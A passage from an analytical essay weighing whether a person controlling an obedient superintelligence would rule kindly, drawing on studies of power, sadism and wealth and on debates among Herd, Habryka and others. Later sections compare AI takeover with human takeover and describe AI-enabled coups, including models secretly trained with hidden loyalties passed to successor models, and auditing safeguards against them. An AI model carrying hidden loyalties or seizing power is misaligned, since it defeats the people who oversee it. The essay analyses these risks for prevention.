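Many people who would have given a dollar apparently wanted to avoid being the meanest player, and giving nothing no longer looked mean once they could take money. A ruler who could do anything to anyone might therefore feel generous for leaving people alone. But List also found that when both players had earned their money by working, about two-thirds of the dictators in the game neither gave nor took. They held back because they felt the other player was entitled to the money, even when nothing else restrained them.

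Herd's ruler could help people without giving anything up, which the standard dictator game does not allow. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) included a choice much closer to his case. Players could give themselves and a stranger 400 units each, or keep 400 and give the stranger 750. About seven in ten gave the stranger 750. The rest chose 400 each, probably because they did not want to end up with less than the stranger. None of the ruler's subjects could overtake him, so he might not have this motive unless he cared about how far ahead he was.

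If abundance makes people kinder, the rich should be kinder than the poor. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) tested this in the Netherlands by putting misaddressed letters through the doors of expensive and cheap homes. Some letters visibly contained cash, while others contained money the finder could not use. Rich households were substantially more likely to return the letters.

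In an earlier draft, *Are the Rich More Selfish Than the Poor?*, Andreoni and colleagues found no difference in how much rich and poor people cared about others, after allowing for financial pressure and for how much more a few euros matter to a poor family. On that reading, wealth changes behaviour because being kind takes less sacrifice when you are rich. That is enough for Herd's forecast if *w* is positive, but wealth does not seem to raise *w*.

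Influential studies by Paul Piff and his colleagues (2012) found that people of higher status behaved less ethically. In two of them, drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers or pedestrians. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two larger attempts to repeat these field studies, with methods registered in advance, and neither found the effect. *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (Ellwood, 2022) describes research in which people of higher status gave more money but less time.

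Lottery winners are better evidence of what wealth does to people than comparisons between rich and poor, which cannot show how a person changes over time. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British winners and found that they moved towards the political right and became less egalitarian after winning, and that larger wins had larger effects. Conservative opinions are not cruelty, but this is some evidence that people who become rich by luck come to think the existing distribution of wealth is fair.

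### Harm without gain

In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh gave pairs of players money and let each player destroy part of the other's without gaining anything. When players could see what the other had done and could retaliate in later rounds, they destroyed money in less than 10% of their decisions. In another version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so victims could not tell who was responsible. Players then destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions.

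Some players were probably bored, or thought the experimenters expected them to use the only option they had. But neither would explain the gap between the two versions, since players had the same option in both. Fear of retaliation or exposure seems to have protected people from one another. Secure power would remove that fear along with the fear that made Maner and Mead's leaders behave badly. Herd discusses the harm insecurity causes but not this protective effect.

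People will sometimes go out of their way to hurt others. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus (2013) found that people who scored high on a test of sadism would do a boring task in order to blast an innocent opponent with noise. Other people might use the noise when it took no effort, but they wouldn't work for it. For the high scorers, *w* was apparently below zero, at least towards a stranger in a laboratory.

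### How common sadism and psychopathy are

There is no reliable count of sadists, because sadism varies by degree and any count depends on where researchers draw the line. Psychopathy, which combines a lack of empathy and remorse with impulsive or antisocial behaviour, is easier to count. A British household survey published in 2009 estimated that about 0.6% of adults had it. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, which is plausible but hard to check.

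Psychopaths are not necessarily sadists, since someone without empathy may be indifferent to suffering rather than enjoy it. Herd thinks that even most psychopaths wish others slightly more good than ill. If he is right, most of them might be tolerable rulers once kindness required no sacrifice, though almost any whim could still outweigh this slight goodwill.

Powerful people are probably morally worse than average. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that malevolent traits help people gain and keep power. Herd agrees that such people are over-represented among the powerful. In 2010 the psychologists Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare assessed 203 American managers and executives and classed about 4% as psychopaths. Companies had chosen these people for management training, so the figure may not hold for leaders in general. Karen Landay and her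 colleagues combined many studies in 2019 and found only a weak tendency for psychopathic people to become leaders.

A weak tendency can add up over several rounds of selection. If 1% of people were psychopaths, and their odds of success at each promotion were 1.3 times as high as everyone else's, they would make up almost 4% of those remaining after five promotions. Nobody knows how many rounds of selection lie between an ordinary person and control of a superintelligence, or how strongly each round would favour psychopaths.

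Standard tests may also miss the most dangerous candidates. *Reimagining malevolence* notes that many psychopathy tests count impulsiveness as a symptom, although patient and self-controlled psychopaths may do more harm in the long run. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely to go to prison than to run an AI company. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, which combines many earlier studies, finds that psychopathy often occurs together with two other worrying traits, narcissism and a willingness to manipulate people.

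### From a short experiment to a long reign

The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment made one decision in a session of about fifteen minutes and earned between $12 and $21. The 40% rate in the laboratory can't be used to estimate how many people would be cruel rulers, because destroying a stranger's pocket money in a game is very different from ordering someone's death. Small stakes weaken both temptation and conscience. The students also knew that researchers had designed the game and would see the results, and that everyone would go home unharmed.

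Differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. It is reasonable to think threatened leaders everywhere undermine talented rivals, and people everywhere behave worse when nobody can trace the harm to them. But *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns that much of this research uses small groups of people from rich Western countries and gives them only slightly more power than others, or only reminds them of having it. Bendahan and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that ask people to remember or imagine power.

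Herd's claim that people change more than they expect has better support. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, people of every age said they had changed a lot in the past decade but expected to change little in the next. Another study compared personality ratings of the same people at 14 and at 77 and found almost no relationship between them. People also tend to become more agreeable as they age.

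However, none of these people held absolute power. Some psychologists think adults mature partly because they have to meet the demands of jobs, marriages and children. A ruler with a superintelligence could escape any demand he disliked. The closest comparison is hereditary monarchs who ruled for decades, but all of them could still lose their lives or thrones.

### Whether a powerful person would listen

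The ruler Herd imagines grows by listening to criticism. Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick (2012) found that people who felt powerful gave an expert's advice no more weight than a novice's, partly because they were overconfident and partly because they felt competitive towards the adviser. When the researchers made powerful people feel that they and the adviser were on the same side, the powerful people paid more attention to expertise. That result fits Herd's argument, because an obedient AI would not be a rival. But Harvard dismissed Gino in 2025 after concluding that she had falsified data in other papers, which she denies. Other researchers should therefore confirm the 2012 findings before anyone relies on them.

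Powerful people may also judge themselves too gently. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* reports five studies in which people who felt powerful condemned cheating more than others did but cheated more themselves. The effect reversed when they thought their power was illegitimate. A ruler who felt guilty about seizing power might therefore be safer than one who believed he deserved it. Diederik Stapel, a co-author, later turned out to have invented the data in dozens of other papers, which is a reason to treat this result cautiously too.

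Herd adds that people tend to double down on bad decisions, and hopes that wiser advice would counteract this. But he also admits that rulers may order their AI to flatter them, in which case they wouldn't get that advice.

### Objections from Herd's readers

One reader argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it, but a superintelligence would supply endless distractions. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets every wish and faces difficulties only on request. Such a child would probably not grow into a wise adult. The comparison is partly unfair, because the reader also assumed that the child's brain would not mature, whereas an adult ruler would already have learned from being refused by other people. But the example does show that safety and unlimited help are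 not enough for moral growth.

The same reader doubted that time would fix this. Herd seems to assume that a ruler who might ask for wisdom on any given day will eventually do so. But the ruler might first ask for something that closes off the possibility, such as having the AI remove his doubts. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of the first request and a 1% chance of the second, and that whichever comes first is permanent. The chance that the ruler ends up wise is

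2 / (2 + 1) = 67%

A longer reign makes a ruler more likely to make one of the requests, but no more likely to make the right one first.

Another reader pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control people's opinions to protect his reputation. Herd agreed that this is a real concern, but replied that wanting to be liked is much less stressful than fearing torture, and that the easiest way to become popular would be to give people what they want. A ruler could also order the AI to make everyone admire him, which Herd thinks need not do much harm and would not satisfy most people who want real approval. But he conceded that being horrible wins status with some crowds. A ruler who mainly wanted the admiration of a few fanatical followers could earn it by persecuting the people they hated.

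Herd told the reader who doubted that rulers would improve that nobody's values need to change. This answer is simpler than the theory that power purifies, but the two are hard to reconcile. The theory says that character follows circumstances, in which case a little goodwill at the start of a reign might not survive a century in which the ruler needs nobody. For that goodwill to last, character would have to be stable, and then secure power probably couldn't do much to increase it.

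## A ruler with an obedient superintelligence

Herd's forecast is about a hypothetical ruler who controls the only superintelligence. It does whatever he intends, its machines can do any work, and it answers his questions truthfully. Nobody can overthrow him.

Of the seven sources of harm, these assumptions remove incompetence, because the AI chooses the means, and insecurity, because the ruler has no rivals. They also remove ignorance if he asks questions and wants the answers. They remove greed for anything that machines can make more of, but not for a particular valley or for power over other people. Ideology, indifference and cruelty remain. In the earlier inequality, *g* and *s* are now zero, so he harms people when *d* > *w* × *h*.

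### Why generosity would cost so little

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence could make his subjects richer than kings just by telling it to. He also suggests that one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone.

Suppose that the AI makes the world economy a million times larger, and the ruler gives everyone else 0.1% of it:

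1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

If the economy grew a million-fold and the ruler kept 99.9% of it, everyone else would share a thousand times today's world output. World output is now about 14,000 dollars per person a year, so the same number of people would each get about 14 million dollars a year. A million-fold increase takes only 20 doublings. If the economy needed as much energy per dollar as it does now, it would use more than 100 times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the machines would have to be in space. That is still only about a twenty-millionth of the energy the Sun gives off.

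Even a ruler with very little goodwill could make this gift. Suppose that he values each doubling of his own wealth equally, and values each doubling of everyone else's by a fraction *w* as much. He then does best by giving away *w* / (1 + *w*) of the total, which is about 0.1% if *w* is a thousandth. Someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year and gives 50 to charity gives the same share of their income.

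This calculation assumes that the ruler values each extra unit of wealth less than the last. That is true of wealth spent on palaces, but not of wealth spent on some other goals. If he wants as many copies of himself as possible, or as many prayers as possible to his god, the thousandth galaxy is worth as much to him as the first. Suppose he values each unit spent on this project at 1 and each unit spent on people at 0.001. He would then spend everything on the project, however rich he is. Herd accepts that a ruler could value other projects so much that nothing is left for people's wellbeing. Most people divide their money among several aims, which supports Herd, but someone who takes over the world may be more single-minded than most.

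### People the ruler does not care about

Few people care equally about everyone. Leopold apparently cared more about Belgians than about Congolese, and Qatar's rulers have given far more to citizens than to migrants. A ruler who cares nothing about a group has no reason to include it in the 0.1%. One reader of Habryka's essay on Vladimir Putin expected Putin to care slightly about ethnic Russians, enough to make them fantastically rich, but did not expect as much of every world leader.

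Another reader of *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* feared indifference more than sadism, because most people have limited concern for at least some other beings. A ruler who doesn't care about a group's suffering might cause it to satisfy his curiosity or taste, or to gain a little efficiency. For example, a ruler who loves wild landscapes and doesn't think about animals might fill planets with animals that starve and eat each other. Habryka replied that a ruler who is completely indifferent to a kind of being would have no reason to create any. That may be true, but it doesn't protect people who already exist, because the ruler would have to feed them, move them or get rid of them.

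The ruler might also overlook his workforce of machines. Herd lists failing to recognise conscious AI as a mistake that a basically good ruler could make and never correct. Habryka doubts that perfected machines would suffer. He argues that the ideal cow for meat production is a mass of muscle and fat cells with no mind, and that an algorithm built for one purpose would not need the capacity to suffer either. Even if it could suffer, he thinks a tiny amount of concern would be enough to design the suffering out. That little concern would be enough only if machines that can't suffer are almost as efficient as machines that can. The ruler would also have to know which machines can suffer. A superintelligence might be able to tell him, but only if he thought to ask.

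### Replacing the people who exist

Cousin_it warns that even a generous ruler could create new beings whom he likes better than us, or keep some people and discard the rest.

Kindness might even encourage him to do this. Suppose that the resources needed to keep one person rich could instead run 1,000 digital minds, each just as happy as that person. A ruler who wanted as much happiness as possible would get a thousand times more by replacing everyone. A special concern for people who already exist would stop him, and so would respect for their right to refuse. Herd expects most people, after long reflection, to want others to be free as well as happy, and calls the result "roughly libertarian utilitarianism". In this case only the wish for others to be free would protect people, and that wish is the part of his prediction that depends most on the ruler's culture.

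Habryka uses a looser standard for a good future. He expects that most people's extrapolated values would lead to a universe full of flourishing beings, but says these might be copies of the ruler, the ruler's children or strange new minds. He could therefore call a future good even if no one alive today were in it. Herd requires both the people living in a future and thoughtful people alive now to approve of it. This is a better test, but a ruler who designs his own subjects can make sure they approve.

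### Kindness that follows a doctrine

A ruler may sincerely want to help people but have a terrible idea of what is good for them. Cousin_it suggests that such a ruler might impose conversion therapy on gay people, or try to create a New Soviet Man. Something similar happened in Canada, where from the 1880s until the 1990s the government and churches put about 150,000 Indigenous children in residential schools to replace their languages and religions. Thousands of the children died. Many officials and teachers thought they were doing the children good, so caring more about them might only have made these adults more determined.

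Free labour and perfect safety would not correct this kind of mistake. The AI could tell the ruler that the children were miserable, but he might think saving their souls justified it. The AI could also change the children so that they were no longer miserable, which would remove the evidence that he was wrong.

Herd thinks that basically good people would allow free speech and thought, because controlling people's minds is obviously evil. But he also considers a future "locked into traditional values of some sort, but with everyone happy" fairly good, and the erasure of cultures bad but better than extinction. So he counts some of what cousin_it fears as a good outcome.

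*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a more extreme case. Fanatics may have what Althaus and his co-authors call "fussy" preferences, meaning they consider almost every possible way of living immoral, including ones in which people flourish. Such a ruler might give each subject 14 million dollars a year but forbid nearly everything they wanted to do with it.

### Rival rulers

The ruler can give wealth away without endangering his power because he has no competitors. If several people each controlled a powerful AI, cousin_it expects the ones who cared least about ordinary people to win, because helping people uses resources that a rival would use to compete.

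How much this matters depends on how long two rulers compete. Suppose their economies would grow at the same rate, but one ruler gives away 1% of everything he has each year. After 20 years his economy is 82% as large as his rival's, and after a century it is 37% as large. If he gives away only 0.1% a year, he still has 90% as much after a century. A ruler can therefore give a little away and still compete if the contest is short, or if it is long but he can survive a 10% disadvantage.

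Herd expects the contest to be short. He told cousin_it that nobody can spend everything on weapons forever without using them, and that even 1% of such a fast-growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. Cousin_it replied that competition can consume any amount of resources, and predicted "competition at the top and impoverishment at the bottom". The early years would be the most dangerous, because a small lead might decide who wins and the economy would not yet be large enough for people to live on a tiny share of it. Herd agrees that rivals would be dangerous, which is one reason he prefers a single ruler.

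Herd thinks a small group that jointly controlled one AI would be safer than a single ruler, provided that the AI prevented the members from gaining anything by fighting one another. If the AI acted on roughly the average of their wishes, one sadist among ten members could not decide everyone's fate.

### What Herd's odds leave out

Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones if one of the people most likely to gain control of a superintelligence did so, though he says his uncertainty is large. These odds leave no probability for outcomes in between. He thinks a permanently mediocre future is unlikely because few people would choose a universe full of suburbs, or empty worlds with a superyacht on each, and never change their minds. The odds are for the long run, and Herd accepts that the first years or decades, which people alive today would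 have to live through, could be rough.

The odds also don't show how bad the very bad outcomes are compared with the good ones. Let *p* be the chance that the ruler is cruel, and suppose that kind and cruel rulers would spend equal shares of their resources on their aims. If each unit spent on good does an amount of good *G*, and each unit spent on harm does an amount of harm *B*, the expected value of handing over control is

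(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *B*

This is zero when *B* / *G* = (1 − *p*) / *p*. If the ratio of harm to good is higher than that, an empty universe would be better than taking the chance.

| Chance that the ruler is cruel | Break-even ratio of harm to good, equal shares | Break-even ratio if a cruel ruler spends a tenth as much on his aims |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 990 |
| 5% | 19 | 190 |
| 10% | 9 | 90 |

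At Herd's most pessimistic estimate, the gamble is worse than nothing if a unit spent on torture is more than nine times as bad as a unit spent on happiness is good. Many people might think it is, since they would not accept one day of the worst possible torture in exchange for nine wonderful days, and some would not accept it for 99.

Habryka expects far more favourable terms. He asked a reader to imagine a wonderful life with a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, a ratio of about three trillion to one, and thought the real ratio of good to harm would probably be even higher. The reader objected that endless torture differs from many separate moments of pain because its length is part of what makes it terrible. The objection is reasonable, and anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for endless torture should reject the gamble at any *p* above zero.

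A positive expected value may still be worse than the alternatives. If the probability *p* of a cruel ruler is 5%, and such a ruler would do ten times as much harm as a kind one would do good, the expected value is 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45 of what a certainly kind ruler would bring. That is better than extinction, but worse than any alternative that reliably achieves half the good of a kind ruler.

Nobody has a good way to estimate *p*. A commenter in a related discussion guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that the figure is about 10% among those who would gain such power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits took part in some of history's greatest catastrophes. This shows that such people can gain power, but not how often they would.

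### Putin's extrapolated volition

Habryka is also optimistic about a single ruler, for somewhat different reasons. He wrote *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* in April 2026, partly in response to people who would rather America race to build AI than slow down and risk China's leaders controlling it. Habryka is more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated volition (what Putin would want after learning and reflecting in safety) would lead to a future full of flourishing people.

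Much of Habryka's argument comes from the theory of winning coalitions, according to which dictators commit their worst acts because they need to keep power. He doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. He argues that Putin has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share, so he would probably want to create things that other humans value too. Habryka thinks people overestimate how evil foreign leaders are because they assume someone who is evil in one way is evil in every way. He also thinks competition for power selects much more strongly for ability than for cruelty.

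Putin does not seem to have needed to invade Ukraine to keep power. His position was secure in early 2022, and the war later led to an armed mutiny. In the summer of 2021 he had published a long essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. One of Habryka's readers expected that Putin would use a superintelligence to take Ukraine and Belarus at once, but that any ruler would soon lose interest in who owned which land. Even if Putin did lose interest, he would already have taken the Ukrainians' country from them.

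Habryka thinks a vengeful ruler would probably not do enough harm to outweigh the good in a universe with trillions of people, because that would require making vast numbers of copies of his enemies to torment. In the table above, a cruel ruler would then devote much less to his aims than a kind one. The argument does not cover rulers who enjoy torture itself, since they might want more of it just as other people want more art. Habryka agrees that this case is harder, and puts the chance that Putin enjoys torture in this way at about 3%.

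Habryka also argues that a ruler who wanted admirers or people to conquer would not necessarily create minds that suffer, because simplified minds that only admired him might serve him better. He thinks only someone who wanted victims with the full depth of human suffering would create them, and that such people are rare. A commenter pointed out that the same reasoning applies to happiness. If simplified minds are enough for admiration, they may also be enough for company, and the ruler would create people with the full depth of human happiness only if he cared about it. This seems right, and it makes both very good and very bad futures less likely. Habryka could still argue that more people want real friends and children than want real victims.

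Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rates "Putin gets AGI" as worse than extinction. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI about as capable as humans at most tasks. Ruthenis thinks many people enjoy having power over others for its own sake. A selfish ruler might also leave most of the universe unused and keep only a small group of people who live and die at his whim, so there would be no vast happy population to outweigh the terror. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and grandchildren, which would eventually fill the universe with people. But a ruler can want a family and still rule everyone else by terror, as several dictators have done.

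### Learning first or locking in first

A reply to Habryka in May 2026 argued that the same person could end up kind or cruel depending on whether he first gained perfect knowledge or the ability to alter his own mind. If Hitler had gained the knowledge first, he might have learned that Jews had not caused the things he blamed on them, and given up his hatred. If he had been able to alter his mind first, he might have made his Nazi beliefs permanent after noticing that learning could weaken them.

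One reader objected that the second Hitler would be making a mistake. If he hated Jews only because he thought they were harming Germany, making the hatred permanent would defeat his own purpose if he was wrong. This is true, but people often protect beliefs that they could in principle test. Another reader suggested that religious people might make their faith permanent.

Extrapolated volition was also designed with this problem in mind. In the original proposal, an AI works out how someone's wishes could develop along many paths, and treats large differences between the results as a sign that it doesn't know what the person wants. That would stop it from acting on whichever path came first. But an obedient AI would follow the ruler's instructions in whatever order he gave them.

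The same reply very roughly estimated that between 5% and 50% of people would still value others' suffering for its own sake after gaining knowledge and complete security. At 50%, the break-even ratio in the earlier calculation falls to one. A reader answered that wanting revenge on particular enemies is very different from wanting suffering on a huge scale. The reader put the share of people who want suffering on that scale at under 5%, arguing that the world would otherwise look very different. The distinction makes 50% hard to believe. But today's world is weaker evidence for the low figure than it seems, because people who want suffering on a huge scale have never had the means to cause it.

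The reply also described rulers who would ruin the future without wanting anyone to suffer. One might believe that death gives life its meaning and make everyone mortal. Another might conclude that all life is suffering and end all life. Herd includes rulers with such strange aims in his own list of risks, so he would accept that kindness isn't enough if a ruler's idea of what people need is strange enough.

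### A ruler who never reflects

Arguments about extrapolated volition assume that the ruler will reflect on what he wants. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Habryka's essay, considers this the main weakness. He worries less about what Putin would want after deep reflection than about the likelihood that Putin would never reflect. People dislike changing their minds, and Putin might ignore an AI whose advice seemed strange or implied that he was a bad person.

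Habryka finds this hard to imagine. Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, probably doesn't want to die, and could spend centuries gradually making himself smarter. Habryka thinks that someone would have to work hard to stay the same for thousands of years.

But people can become smarter without questioning their values. As another commenter pointed out, Putin could learn physics, strategy and medicine without changing his idea of a good world. Greater intelligence would then make him better at getting what he already wanted. He might even decide to make his values permanent, because someone who wants a certain future has a reason to stop his later self from wanting a different one.

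Habryka accepts part of this, writing that most worlds in which Putin gained power "would probably be much dumber" than the one in his essay, and that his argument does not cover them. This greatly limits the essay's use for predicting how a real ruler would behave. Herd's argument from cheap generosity holds up better, because a ruler could tell his AI to make everyone rich without thinking deeply about anything.

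### Whether an AI would rule better

An AI that seized power for itself might be no worse than a human ruler with an obedient superintelligence. Tom Davidson compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. He starts by observing that today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in people, whereas companies train AI to be helpful and kind, and can monitor its behaviour much more closely than society monitors people.

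However, an AI or a person that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. Davidson thinks we know much less about the values of future AI than about human values, so AI could turn out much better or much worse. To see why this matters, suppose we score values out of 100, scores follow a bell curve, and only AIs and people scoring below 20 try to seize power.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Average score of those that seize power |
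|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 15 | 14 |
| AIs | 70 | 30 | 8 |

The AIs have better values on average, but those that seize power are worse than the humans who do.

Davidson thinks this picture is too simple. Whether an AI takes over depends more on its willingness to obey people and respect the law than on how good its aims are. If an AI took over, its makers would have failed to make it obedient, but they might still have given it fairly good aims. Humans who seize power are probably unusually self-obsessed. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but warns that future models will train more on tasks such as programming, which reward success rather than kindness.

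Davidson also argues, in Herd's favour, that people with dark personality traits often hurt others to get something, and that a world leader with very advanced technology and plenty of everything would have less reason to do so. Such a person might behave better once firmly in power. But revenge and sadism would remain as motives, because wealth does not satisfy them.

Habryka reaches the opposite conclusion and would choose Putin's extrapolated values over those of today's AI models left to themselves. Davidson relies on how models behave while people train and watch them, and Habryka relies on what humans have in common. Neither kind of evidence shows what an AI or a person would do with unlimited power.

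### Few controllers or many

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that a single ruler may be less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent weapons and build better AI. He compares such an AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke". For everyone to be safe, defence would have to beat attack for every weapon anyone could invent. Otherwise somebody would have to watch every factory and computer in the world, and whoever did that would have the concentrated power that sharing AI was supposed to prevent.

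Suppose that each person who might control such an AI has a 5% chance of being very bad. A single controller is then very bad 5% of the time. With 100 independent controllers, the chance that at least one is very bad is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

But if one of 100 equals is cruel, the other 99 may be able to stop him, which nobody could do if he had sole control. The comparison therefore depends on whether the 99 could stop him in time.

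Cousin_it thinks defenders could usually stop attacks, because their technology would improve too. If somebody made a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI could design a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and government AI could block a cyberattack. He expects powerful states to detect larger weapons, such as nuclear bombs, before anyone could use them. Ordinary people would use their AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to power. He admits that somebody might invent a weapon with no defence, but considers the danger from all-powerful rulers much more certain.

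Herd replies that a state strong enough to stop every attacker is also strong enough to crush anyone it chooses. This is a serious problem for cousin_it, whose world depends on powerful states that stay accountable to their citizens. Democratic states stay accountable today partly because soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and AI could replace both. Herd has a similar problem. His ruler would also need enormous power over everyone to stop others from building a rival AI, and people would have only the ruler's goodwill to protect them.

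They disagree less than this suggests. Herd thinks sharing current AI models widely probably makes the world safer, and would restrict access only when AI could threaten humanity as a whole. Both would prefer to build no superintelligence, or one that follows good values instead of one person's orders. Herd also says slowing or pausing AI development would be better than accepting a single ruler, but he doubts either will happen.

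A reader of their debate pointed out that AI companies already offer something in between. Millions of people use the same AI, but the company blocks requests for help with things like building a nuclear weapon. The reader wanted these restrictions to be set more democratically, and wanted to make it much harder for anyone, including the company or a head of state, to take over the AI. Many people could then use a powerful AI without being able to turn it into a weapon.

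### Safeguards against a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways one person or a small group could gain this kind of control, even in a democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. The head of an AI company could secretly make its AI loyal to him and have it pass that loyalty on to later models, and eventually to the army's robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, so controlling part of an army's machines might be enough.

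| Danger | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI that obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup; prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage one |
| Secret loyalties | Let independent auditors examine models and their training data; divide development among separate teams; use several companies' AI to build military systems |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Share its abilities with lawmakers, auditors and oversight bodies, and with the public where that is safe; avoid a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks |

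Auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only use the model from outside did not. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each model immediately after training and store copies in several places, so that others would notice if anyone changed the model.

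These rules have weaknesses. An AI that obeys the law offers little protection if the leader can change the law, and Davidson and colleagues admit that some steps towards a coup may be legal. An AI may also struggle to tell a coup from ordinary politics, since both can involve lobbying and strategy. Rules that are too strict would make AI less useful, which would give a leader an excuse to remove them.

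A leader who wanted power would have good reason to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues still think they would help, because a government cannot rewrite a company's contract terms by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Safeguards that hardly slow anyone's work are also harder to argue against. And some leaders may never plan a coup but would take power if they found they could do it easily. Nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support limits now.

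Herd asks whether a person with unlimited power would be kind. The safeguards are meant to stop anyone from getting that power, so they do not depend on the ruler's character. They would have to be in place before AI could help with a coup, because a ruler who already had an obedient superintelligence could order it to remove them.
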